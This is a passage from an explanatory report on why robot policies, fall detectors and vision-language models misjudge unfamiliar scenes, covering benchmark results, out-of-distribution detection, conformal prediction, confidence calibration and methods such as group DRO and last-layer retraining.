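| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

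The camera could move up to twice as far from the scene, or around it by as much as 75 degrees. Only the camera that films the whole scene moved, so policies that also used a wrist camera still had one familiar view. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time after these changes.

New backgrounds, such as different walls and tabletops, did comparatively little harm, although video models in other tests had relied on the background to name an action. The position of objects in the image mattered more. In an extreme case from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy's success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved, but by less than two percentage points under new lighting, backgrounds or image noise. The policy had learned to turn positions on a grid of image patches into movements,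 and moving the camera puts the same object in a different patch.

The good results with reworded instructions are misleading, because rewording does little harm if the policy barely uses the instruction. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object.

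*LangForce* (2026) helps to explain why a policy might learn to ignore the instruction. In three groups of tasks, each scene had only one task, and a model trained only on images succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of attempts. In a fourth group, where the same scene could have several tasks, it succeeded in 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for a model that also received instructions. In most of the training data, the task could be identified from the scene alone, just as "fall" could be predicted from the carpet.

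Unusual wording can still disrupt a policy. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the original instruction but added irrelevant clauses. A single clause made OpenVLA-OFT and one other policy fail almost every time, while the other five kept roughly 60% to 73% of their usual success. Some of the rewritten instructions in *LIBERO-Plus* also contained irrelevant details, but OpenVLA-OFT did much better with those, so the exact form of the added text seems to matter.

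Across the 22 kinds of change in *LIBERO-MOR*, the seven policies' average success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. These averages depend on the mix of changes, ten of which affect the images, and can also depend on how researchers build the test. In *LIBERO-MOR*, noise in the gripper's reported position cut every policy's success rate by about half or more, but *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) found that completely corrupting the arm's reported position left OpenVLA-OFT's success rate at 97.0% on one group of tasks.

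### Reaching for the old place

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of robots repeating memorised movements. A policy that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket picked up a can of soup when it stood in the bottle's place, and grasped at the air when nothing was there. It still fetched the dressing when the instruction was a string of random letters.

In one test, the robot policies OpenVLA and π0 failed every time an object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. A newer policy, π0.5, still had some success up to about 0.4 units. The layout scores in *LIBERO-Plus* are higher partly because they include scenes where the only change was extra objects, which the policies handled better than moved targets.

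Li and colleagues separated the effect of an object's position from that of its appearance. Adding an extra object in the target's colour lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.0% to 92.8%. When the extra object stood in the target's usual place, the rate fell to 4.3%. π0.5's success rate fell from 97.2% to 93.0% with the first change and to 22.3% with the second.

When the target was hidden, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 91.3% of the time and π0.5 93.4%. This suggests that the policies relied on the object's usual position, although some masks hid only part of the object or hid it for only part of the task. Hiding the gripper or the points of contact lowered the rates to 16.2% and 47.5%. The policies therefore used the images to guide the gripper, but often not to decide where it should go.

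A policy can also send the gripper to the wrong place after its network has located the object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved an object and examined the attention of the policy π0.5. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much one part of a network's input affects the processing of another. The attention from the object's name shifted to the object's new position in the image, but the gripper closed on the object in only 42 of 200 attempts and usually went to the old position.

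To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction affects the movement. On a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, so the network was using what it had found in the image. Blocking the direct route from the words to the movement raised it to 64, because the object's name was also triggering a memorised movement, which usually had the stronger effect.

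With every object in its usual place, the policy reached the target in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct route. Both routes lead to the same spot in that arrangement, so an ordinary test can't reveal the conflict. Better perception alone might not solve this problem. It would not have stopped the robotaxis that drove past a school bus, because they had already detected the bus.

Three of the other policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, failed in a different way. When Zhang and colleagues asked for another object in a familiar scene, the arm went to the location from the scene's original task.

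### Newer policies and real rooms

Scores on these tests have risen quickly. The best existing policy tested in *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 69.6% overall. By October 2026, the policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) had reached 87.8%, and π0.5 was 2.1 points behind. The new policy succeeded 96.2% of the time from changed starting poses, one of the hardest changes a year earlier. *ΔWAM* still lists new viewpoints and large rearrangements as unsolved.

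Some of the progress may be limited to the kinds of change included in the training data. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. *LIBERO-RIG* tested a similar model on other changes to a robot's hardware. The extra training had helped with the kinds of camera change it included, but made almost no difference to anything else.

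Failures seen in simulation can also occur on a real robot arm. Li and colleagues moved the target a short distance and put another object in its place. π0.5's success rate fell from 100% to 10% on one task and to 0% on another. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, but a drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Other changes to real scenes have affected some policies much more than others. In *DAM-VLA* (2026), a policy called CogACT succeeded in 65.7% of attempts in familiar conditions and 60.0% with new backgrounds, objects and distractions. With 80 attempts in total, the difference could easily be due to chance. The training recordings already varied the objects' positions and the lighting, which may have helped. In *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026), similar changes reduced the success rates of two other policies, ACT and TinyVLA, almost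 to zero.

For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen and colleagues tested robots in far more places, running 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, in September and October 2026. In each comparison, two AI systems attempted the same task with the same robot and objects, without any training for that task. General AI agents did about as well as specialised vision-language-action models (VLAs), and none of the systems completed tasks reliably. The comparisons don't measure how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar surroundings.

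A second part of the study shows that robots can also fail in familiar surroundings. For each task, Nguyen and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations with the same robot at the test site and trained every policy on them. On the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid, no policy completed any of the five tasks, and the policies got 13% to 23% of the way on average. A humanoid that fails in the family's living room might therefore also have failed in the laboratory.

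Ai and colleagues report more encouraging results for π0.7. In their tests, it followed varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, and folded a T-shirt with a robot whose own training recordings included no laundry. The developer ran these tests itself, whereas *RoboColosseum* compared systems from several developers.

### Noticing that something went wrong

A robot that drops the sword on the way to the basket can pick it up again only if it detects the drop. *FAER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general models can recognise such failures. Its 3,323 simulated household episodes show a robot dropping an object, failing to find it or failing to grasp it. In the main version of the test, a model receives four images, the task and a list of earlier actions, and is asked whether anything unexpected happened. About half of the test cases contain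 no failure.

The average accuracy was 56.1%, where guessing would give about 50%. The weaker models mostly gave the same answer every time:

| Model | Failures detected | Reported failures that were real | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.2% | 100% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion parameters | 93.3% | 50.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 70.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3% | 72.6% | 70.9% |

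Detecting the failure was much harder than choosing what to do about it. When Song and colleagues told GPT-4o what had gone wrong, it chose the right next action 99.7% of the time, and it did equally well without images.

Poor perception explains some of the errors. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 62.3% of the time with images, while a text-only model from the same family was right 73.6% of the time with a written description from the simulator. Even with an accurate description, the text model got about a quarter of the cases wrong. The task is difficult because in a failed search, for example, the robot is standing in the wrong room but nothing in the images looks unusual, so a model has to compare them with what the robot was trying to do.

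*FAER* uses simulated episodes and tests general question-answering models, not dedicated monitors that track a robot's policy while it runs. The newest model it tests is Gemini 3 Flash, so current models may do better.

### Robots that look for falls

A social robot could respond to a fall by driving over and asking whether the person is all right. In *Vision–Language Models for Fall Detection in Socially Assistive Robotics*, Shahabian Alashti, Ghamati and colleagues tested a detector meant for such a robot. They used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and did not train it on falls. The detector compares the middle frame of each 32-frame window with 99 descriptions of falls and 99 descriptions of other activities.

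The detector subtracts the average similarity to the second group from the average similarity to the first. It converts this difference, Δ, into the probability of a fall with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/0.1)). If the averages were 0.26 and 0.25, the probability would be 52.5%, just above the threshold of 50%. A small change in the descriptions could therefore reverse the answer. A video counts as a fall if at least half of its windows do.

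The detector recognised all 20 falls in the test and raised three false alarms on 20 other videos, for an accuracy of 92.5%. Adding a small classifier trained on 16 labelled videos raised accuracy to 100%. The researchers chose those 16 videos without regard to the test set, so some may also have been in the test.

The test was also unusually easy. The falls came from one dataset and the other videos from another, so differences in filming could have helped separate them. The people in the second dataset were boxing, clapping, waving, walking, jogging or running. None of them lay down or played dead. One of the fall descriptions, "a person falling and remaining on the floor", would fit a single frame of the girl on the carpet quite well.

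The rule that half the windows must show a fall suits short clips better than a robot that films all day. If the grandfather fell near the end of a ten-minute recording, most windows would show him before the fall, so the rule would miss the fall. Shahabian Alashti and colleagues did not run the detector on a robot, so they could not test a robot's main advantage over the bookshelf camera, its ability to drive around the sofa for a better view.

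### A kick during a performance

In 2026, a Unitree G1 kicked a child during a performance. Reports describe the movement as part of a programmed routine. If so, the robot did not misread the child's behaviour, because the routine didn't depend on what the child was doing. The problem was that the robot kept moving with a child within reach. A sensor that stopped it whenever anyone came too close might have prevented the kick without recognising any behaviour.

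There seem to be few, if any, well-documented cases in which a household or performing robot harmed someone because it misread what the person was doing. Such a case is hard to establish from video of an accident, which shows how the robot moved but not what its software detected or predicted. Investigators did have a record of what the software detected and predicted for Uber's test car in Tempe. The controlled tests of home robots measure whether an arm can find a bowl or a bottle, not whether a robot can tell that a child on the floor is playing.

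## Can a system tell when it does not recognise a situation?

A system can often tell that it does not recognise a situation if the situation looks unlike anything in its training data, but it does so much less reliably if the situation looks familiar. A balloon drifting in front of the camera is fairly easy to flag, but the girl playing dead is hard because her clip may look more like a typical fall in the training data than many real falls do.

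Researchers call this task OOD detection. Most methods compute one number for each input and flag the input if that number passes a threshold.

### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the largest softmax share, max p(y | x). If the top label gets only 67%, as it did for the girl's clip earlier, a system could report that it is unsure. But the softmax only compares labels with one another. A clip with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 gets the same shares as one with scores of 12, 11 and 10, although the second clip matches every label much more strongly.

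The energy score keeps that difference. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines its basic form as E(x) = −log Σ e^(fᵢ(x)), where fᵢ(x) is the raw score for label i. The energy is −2.4 for the first set of scores and −12.4 for the second. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave its top label a softmax score of 99% for a picture of a house number and 100% for a familiar photograph. The energies were further apart, at −7.11 and −11.19. They also tested both scores on six sets of unfamiliar images and set the thresholds to accept 95% of the familiar ones. On average, the softmax score wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images, and the energy score 33%.

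Other methods measure how far the new representation is from those of the training examples. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes two common versions. One takes the distance to the k-th nearest training example. The other, the Mahalanobis distance, compares the representation z with the average μ of a class and allows for how much the class varies in each direction:

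d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the class. If the numbers in the representation vary independently, d² is the sum of ((zᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)², so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the class varies little.

A developer can also train several networks and measure how much they disagree. If five networks give "fall" probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 20% and 10%, the average is 60% with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. Five networks that all give 60% have the same average but no disagreement. This method could flag the grandfather's slide off the sofa if some networks had learned to recognise falls by speed and others by stillness. It won't flag a clip if all the networks learned the same shortcut. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that such estimates can become less reliable when conditions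 change.

### Two clusters and three new clips

Suppose a network represents each clip by just two numbers. The training falls cluster around (2, 0), and the clips of people lying down cluster around (−2, 0). Both clusters have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the two labels are equally common, the probability of "fall" at a point (a, b) is 1 / (1 + e^(−4a)). A distance threshold of 2.45 accepts about 95% of the training clips. Three new clips then arrive:

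| Clip | Representation | Probability of "fall" | Distance to nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl plays dead | (1.5, 0.5) | 99.8% | 0.7 |
| Her grandfather slides off the sofa | (0, 0.5) | 50% | 2.1 |
| A balloon covers the lens | (1, 7) | 98.2% | 7.1 |

The distance flags the balloon, and the low softmax share flags the grandfather's slide, but neither flags the girl. Her clip is closer to the centre of the fall cluster than 78% of the training falls, so any distance threshold that flagged her would also flag those falls.

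The energy score would probably miss the balloon too. The last layer needs only the first number to separate the two labels, so the raw scores, and the energy computed from them, may not depend on the second number. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of every method that uses only the raw scores.

A third number might separate the girl's game from a fall, but training for the two labels does little to preserve one. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites research showing that differences between examples of the same class shrink towards zero as training continues, and that this makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

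### Inputs close to the training classes

Researchers call inputs like the balloon far-OOD and inputs like the girl's game near-OOD. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, compared 18 detectors on both kinds, using image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect detector 100. These are the results for one of the networks, a vision transformer:

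| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax share | 73.5 | 86.0 |
| Energy | 62.4 | 79.0 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 79.0 | 92.7 |

All four scores did worse on near-OOD images. Energy did worse than the softmax share here, but on ResNet-50, an older type of network, it did about as well on near-OOD images and better on far-OOD ones. So the advantage Liu and colleagues found depends on the network.

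Shin and Kim attribute the gap to which features an image activates. A far-OOD image activates few of the features typical of the class the network assigns it to, whereas a near-OOD image activates them much as a real member of the class would. Their method finds the 16 most active features of each class and measures the Mahalanobis distance using only those. Adding it to existing detectors improved near-OOD detection in all 126 combinations they tried. Added to the ordinary Mahalanobis score, it raised the AUROC from 79.0 to 80.9, so the detector still wrongly ranked about one in five pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector built on CLIP that reached 84.2 on one near-OOD collection.

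These results come from photographs of objects, and there seems to be no comparable test with children's games and falls. Such a test would be easy to get wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test of whether a detector could recognise an unfamiliar class that resembled familiar ones. The detector scored 32.6, far worse than guessing, because the class meant to be unfamiliar was in the training data. Researchers who tested a commercial vision-language model on children's games would rarely know whether it had trained on similar clips.

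*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises the more basic objection that these methods measure whether a representation is unusual or a prediction has low confidence, not whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. Even a perfect test for that would be only partly useful to a family, because a VLM might correctly describe a game unlike any in its training data, and a fall detector can mislabel an ordinary clip.

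### What theory rules out

An OOD detector usually learns only from familiar examples but has to reject unfamiliar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest that any detector of its type could achieve. This has to hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

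Detection has been proved not to be learnable if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, because the two may overlap. Suppose the training set contains falls but no games, the girl's game and a real fall produce exactly the same clip, and a share u of such clips in the home are games. A detector that accepts these clips as familiar is wrong about a share u of them, and one that rejects them is wrong about 1 − u. The better choice depends on u, but the training set contains no information about u.

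Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable for a broad class of detectors of limited complexity. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the detector can't determine whether a clip that lands in a gap shows a slightly different fall or a game. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that allowing detectors of any complexity doesn't solve this problem.

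They also proved that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. The balloon meets this condition, but the girl's game doesn't if its representation nearly matches that of a fall. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that detection can work for images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style.

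The impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every kind of unfamiliar input, but they don't show that a particular detector must fail on children's games. They also assume that the developer has no examples of what the detector should reject, so a developer who collects clips of games faces a different problem. Switching to the AUROC as the measure of success doesn't avoid the limits, since Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar theorems for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

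### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that keeps the error rate at or below a chosen level. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) contains a simple example. The researchers recorded 19 successful runs of a robot, noted the highest warning score in each, and used the largest of the 19 as the threshold. If another successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new run sets off a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

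For a classifier, the method produces a set of labels instead of a single one. A developer takes n labelled clips that were not in the training set and computes s = 1 − p(correct label) for each. With n = 99 and an allowed error rate α of 10%, the threshold q is the 90th smallest of these values, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. For a new clip x, the system reports every label y for which 1 − p(y | x) is at most q. If q is 0.8, it reports every label with a share of at least 20%. The girl's clip, with 67% for "fall", 24% for "lie down" and 9% for "jump", gets the set {"fall", "lie down"}, so her father can see that the system could not distinguish between the two.

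*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states the guarantee as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(X) is the reported set and Y is the correct label. The guarantee holds however bad the underlying model is, but a bad model will produce sets too large to be useful.

The guarantee requires the clips used to set the threshold and the new clip to be exchangeable. As *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains, this means their joint probability stays the same if their order changes. Staged falls from a laboratory and a game in the family's living room are not exchangeable, so if the threshold was set on the staged falls, the guarantee does not cover the game.

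Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all clips, so, like specificity, it can hide failures on one kind of clip. If 50 of 1,000 clips show children playing, the sets could miss the correct label for all 50 and still meet the 90% target. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the same rate for each individual input unless it always reports every label.

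### Asking a model how sure it is

A VLM can output a confidence level in words or numbers. This is useful only if the confidence is well calibrated, so that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right, or is at least lower when the answer is wrong.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small models on degraded images and compared the probability each model internally assigned to its answer with the confidence it stated. The internal probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 99, while stated confidence did no better than chance.

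That 99 may not apply to the girl's game. A blurred image can lead a model to spread its probability over several answers, but a sharp clip of a child lying on the carpet may not. Companies that sell access to a model also don't always give developers its internal probabilities.

Training can change how a model reports its confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a method that makes a model give separate confidences for what it saw, v, and for its reasoning, r. The method combines them with the harmonic mean, 2vr / (v + r). If a model is 90% sure of its reasoning but 30% sure that it saw a collapse, its combined confidence is 45%.

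But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence often depends little on the analysis it has just written. When the researchers varied parts of that analysis, Qwen3-VL-8B's stated visual confidence barely changed in about 64% to 73% of cases. After VL-Calibration training, it barely changed in 70% to 79%. A model could therefore describe a girl bending her knees before she drops and still state the same confidence in "fall" as it would after describing a collapse.

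### Failure detectors for robots

Researchers have tested these ideas most directly on robot arms, where they can check whether the task succeeded. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. It scores how unusual the situation is at each moment and uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes over the course of the task. With the best version for each task, balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots.

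FAIL-Detect sometimes flagged successful runs when conditions were unfamiliar. In one test, a robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. With thresholds set on familiar runs, most versions of the detector did worse under such changed starting conditions, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that the successful runs were often slow or jerky, so some of these alarms may have been reasonable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that the conformal threshold limits false alarms under familiar conditions, but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch failures or avoid false alarms when a robot succeeds in an unfamiliar setting.

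*SAFE* (2025) uses failed runs as well. The paper reports that the internal representations of a robot's vision-language-action model moved into a similar region when the robot was failing, even on different tasks. A small network trained to recognise this reached an average AUROC of 78.0 on simulated tasks absent from its training data, compared with 73.9 for the best distance-based score and 61.6 for the best score based on the model's output probabilities.

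Larger changes on a real robot were much harder to handle. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the SAFE method with new objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks. For the policy π0, SAFE's F1 score was 41, averaged over nine threshold settings. Reporting a failure every time would have scored 73, because about 58% of the runs failed. The researchers then added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. This raised the score to 54, still below 73. For another policy, π0-FAST, the same change raised the score from 75 to 81, slightly above the 77 for always reporting a failure.

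*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a Mahalanobis distance with a check on the robot's plans. The robot replans before it has finished each action chunk, so consecutive chunks overlap. If they keep specifying different actions for the same moment, the robot is probably in trouble. The combined detector worked well on some real tasks and poorly on others. The area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 1.00 for one policy in a kitchen task but 0.63 for another policy in a task with cups.

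Although a fall detector makes no plans to compare, a similar check could look for contradictions between its labels for overlapping clips. This would help with a clip near the border between two labels, but not if the detector confidently labelled every clip of the girl on the carpet "fallen".

Another approach is to have a second model judge whether something unusual matters. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), a detector flags anything unusual, and a vision-language model then discards harmless changes. In a home, the vision-language model would still have to decide whether an unusual drop to the floor was play or a fall.

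### Declining to answer

A system that can rank its answers by confidence can decline to give the least certain ones. Suppose a detector judges 1,000 clips:

| Confidence | Clips | Correct | Accuracy if the system declines all clips below this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 600 | 588 | 98.0% |
| 80% to 95% | 200 | 180 | 96.0% |
| 60% to 80% | 120 | 84 | 92.6% |
| Below 60% | 80 | 40 | 89.2% |

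If the system answers for every clip, it is right about 89.2% of them. If it declines to answer for the fifth it is least certain about, its accuracy on the rest rises to 96.0%. But suppose 10 of the errors are playful tumbles that the system labels "fall" with 99% confidence. Having it answer only when its confidence is above 95% would remove most of the other errors but none of these, so they would go from 10 of 108 errors to 10 of 12.

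The system also has to do something with the clips it declines. If it sends no message, the result for the grandfather is the same as if it had answered "no fall". It could instead keep watching for another half minute, since the girl will probably get up when her game ends. It could also ask aloud whether everyone is all right, or send her father the clip marked "unsure". Each question takes someone's attention. If a system reviewed 125 clips a day, about as many as the one Junca and Junca tested, and declined a fifth of them, it would ask 25 questions a day.

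A car has less time, because it keeps moving while the software is undecided. Slowing down early is often the best response, since it shortens the distance the car needs to stop. The car can also request guidance from a remote worker, although the worker in the Austin school-bus case gave the wrong answer. Pulling over is a common fallback, but it relies on the software having correctly detected what is around the car. In San Francisco, the Cruise robotaxi tried to pull over while a woman was trapped underneath it.

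## What reduces the confusion, and what does it cost?

Developers can reduce the confusion with better training clips, a different training method, more sensors, a more suitable threshold or a check before the system calls for help. Changes to training mostly fix confusions that developers anticipated. Asking the person whether they are all right also stops unforeseen false alarms, but it interrupts people and doesn't help when the system misses a fall.

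### Training on matched clips

A matched pair is two clips that look alike but need different labels, such as the girl throwing herself onto the carpet in a game and the girl tripping over its edge. A model that judges by the carpet gives both clips the same score. Its average loss is lowest when it scores each clip 50% for "fall", but that loss is still 0.69, no better than guessing. The model has to use the girl's movement to lower the loss further.

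In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried such training on physical events. They made 828 pairs of short clips, partly by editing real videos and partly with video generators. Some pairs contrast an expected event with a surprising one, such as a ball that hits a row of dominoes and a ball that rolls past them. Others contrast a possible event with an impossible one, such as a campfire burning underwater.

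Before training, the VLM InternVL2.5-8B judged both clips correctly in 13.1% of the 168 test pairs. Ordinary training on the other 660 pairs raised this to 29.2%, and teaching the model to describe what it observed before giving a verdict raised it to 36.3%. Processing an expected and an unexpected clip from the same category together raised it to 42.9%. Using true matched pairs instead raised it to 45.8%, so the matching itself added only about three points.

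The model also got worse at ordinary clips. Its accuracy on the expected events dropped from 98.8% to 92.3%, and a second model's dropped from 97.6% to 84.5%. A fall detector with the same side effect would start to miss obvious falls after being trained on games.

The training helped mainly with the kinds of confusion it included. When Zhao and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B only on impossible events, its score on surprising but possible ones fell from 36.6% to 29.3%. On an outside test of possible and impossible events, the fully trained model was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector trained on games and falls might therefore be no better at distinguishing a nap on the carpet from a collapse.

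Matching pairs of real and playful falls are also hard to film. An actor who trips on purpose is still pretending, and nobody should make a child or an old man fall for a dataset. Playful look-alikes are much easier to collect, since a family could record a week of games and the developers could add them as non-falls. But if the training set contains hundreds of games from that living room and no falls, the model may learn never to report a fall there.

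### Erasing the danger

Matched clips can also test whether a model reacts to the right thing. In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, Vasileva (2026) digitally erased the other road user from 207 videos of real traffic accidents. A second version only recoloured that road user, to allow for any effect of the editing. Six models then judged whether to warn of danger half a second before the impact. Compared with recolouring, erasing the road user lowered the warning rate by 62 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and by 16 for Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL, the weakest model.

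Some warnings remained, partly because the editing didn't always work. Two people checked 100 of the edited clips and found that in 19 the road user was still visible or the software had put something else there. In the other 81, a person who didn't know the purpose of the edits would have warned of danger in 6, compared with 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 25 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 was also quick to warn in the original videos. One second before the marked start of the danger, it warned in 57% of the clips that people had rated, while people warned in 25%.

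Without the check of the edits, the test would have been unfair to GPT-6 Astra, because 13 of its 23 remaining warnings came from the 19 failed edits. A developer could test the girl's clip the same way, by erasing the toy sword or the carpet to see whether the answer changes. The test covers only objects that someone thinks to erase, and a person has to check the edits.

### Giving the worst group more weight

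In the earlier example of 1,000 falls and 1,000 games, ordinary training favoured the setting, which gave 95% accuracy overall but the wrong answer for every indoor game. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, would favour the movement, which is right about 90% of the clips in every group, because it minimises the loss of the worst-performing group:

θ* = argmin_θ max_g L_g(θ)

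Here θ stands for the network's weights, g for a group such as "games indoors", and L_g for the average loss on the training clips in that group. In practice, the training program keeps a separate weight for each group, raises it while the group's loss is high, and makes larger corrections for clips from groups with high weights.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 63.7% to 91.4% but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Drawing training images from each group equally often raised accuracy on the worst group to 88.0%, so most of the gain came from better balance.

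Group DRO fails if the network memorises the rare images, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is little left to correct. On a dataset of faces, accuracy on the worst group was at first 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. It rose to 86.7% only after Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder.

### Retraining the last layer

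Another method needs less computation because it changes only the step that turns the representation into scores. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network trained on Waterbirds had learned to recognise the birds even though it often judged by the background. Its accuracy on the group it classified worst was 73.8% with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with plain grey ones.

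They therefore kept the representation and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. In their main test, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Once the representations are available, the retraining takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with more than a million images. But *A²* (2026) points out that retraining the last layer acts only after the misleading feature has entered the representation. If the girl's game and a real fall have nearly the same representation, a new last layer can't separate them.

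Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the method works mainly because the groups are better balanced in the second set. When that set had the same proportions as the original training data, retraining brought no improvement. A developer therefore still has to find enough clips of games played indoors, and someone has to label them as games.

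Developers who have very few such examples can hardly tell whether a correction has worked. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared group DRO, last-layer retraining and other methods on small image datasets. In most of these datasets, the rarest group had 8 images for training and 2 for choosing between versions of a model. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice is unreliable. The most consistent method tested adds altered copies of the training images to break the misleading link, much as matched pairs do.

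All these results come from images or text. *Every Subtlety Counts* (2025) describes distributionally robust optimisation as unexplored for telling similar actions apart in video, and applies it to very small movements that vary from person to person. It is therefore still unknown whether the gains on Waterbirds would carry over to distinguishing playing from falling.

Both methods also depend on a list of groups, which covers only the confusions that developers already know about. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a network to rely less on backgrounds, it improved only slightly on artistic renderings of objects, where the background was not the main problem. Correcting one shortcut can also strengthen another, according to research cited in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024). For example, a detector that stops relying on the carpet might rely more on the toy sword.

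### Longer clips and more attention to movement

A longer clip can supply evidence that a short one lacks. Vasileva had three people rate the danger in traffic videos at several moments, then compared their ratings from before and after the marked start of the danger. A score of 1 means the later moment always seemed more dangerous, and 0.5 means no difference. On the clips with enough footage, their score was 0.72 half a second after the start and 0.84 one second later. A fall detector can usually wait for that extra second, although a car often can't.

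Longer footage helps only if the model uses it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) presents 320 questions about videos that last 15 minutes on average. The full video shows the right answer to each question, but the question alone or a short, striking scene suggests a particular wrong one. The moment when the girl hits the carpet could mislead a model in the same way, even if the clip also includes the game before it.

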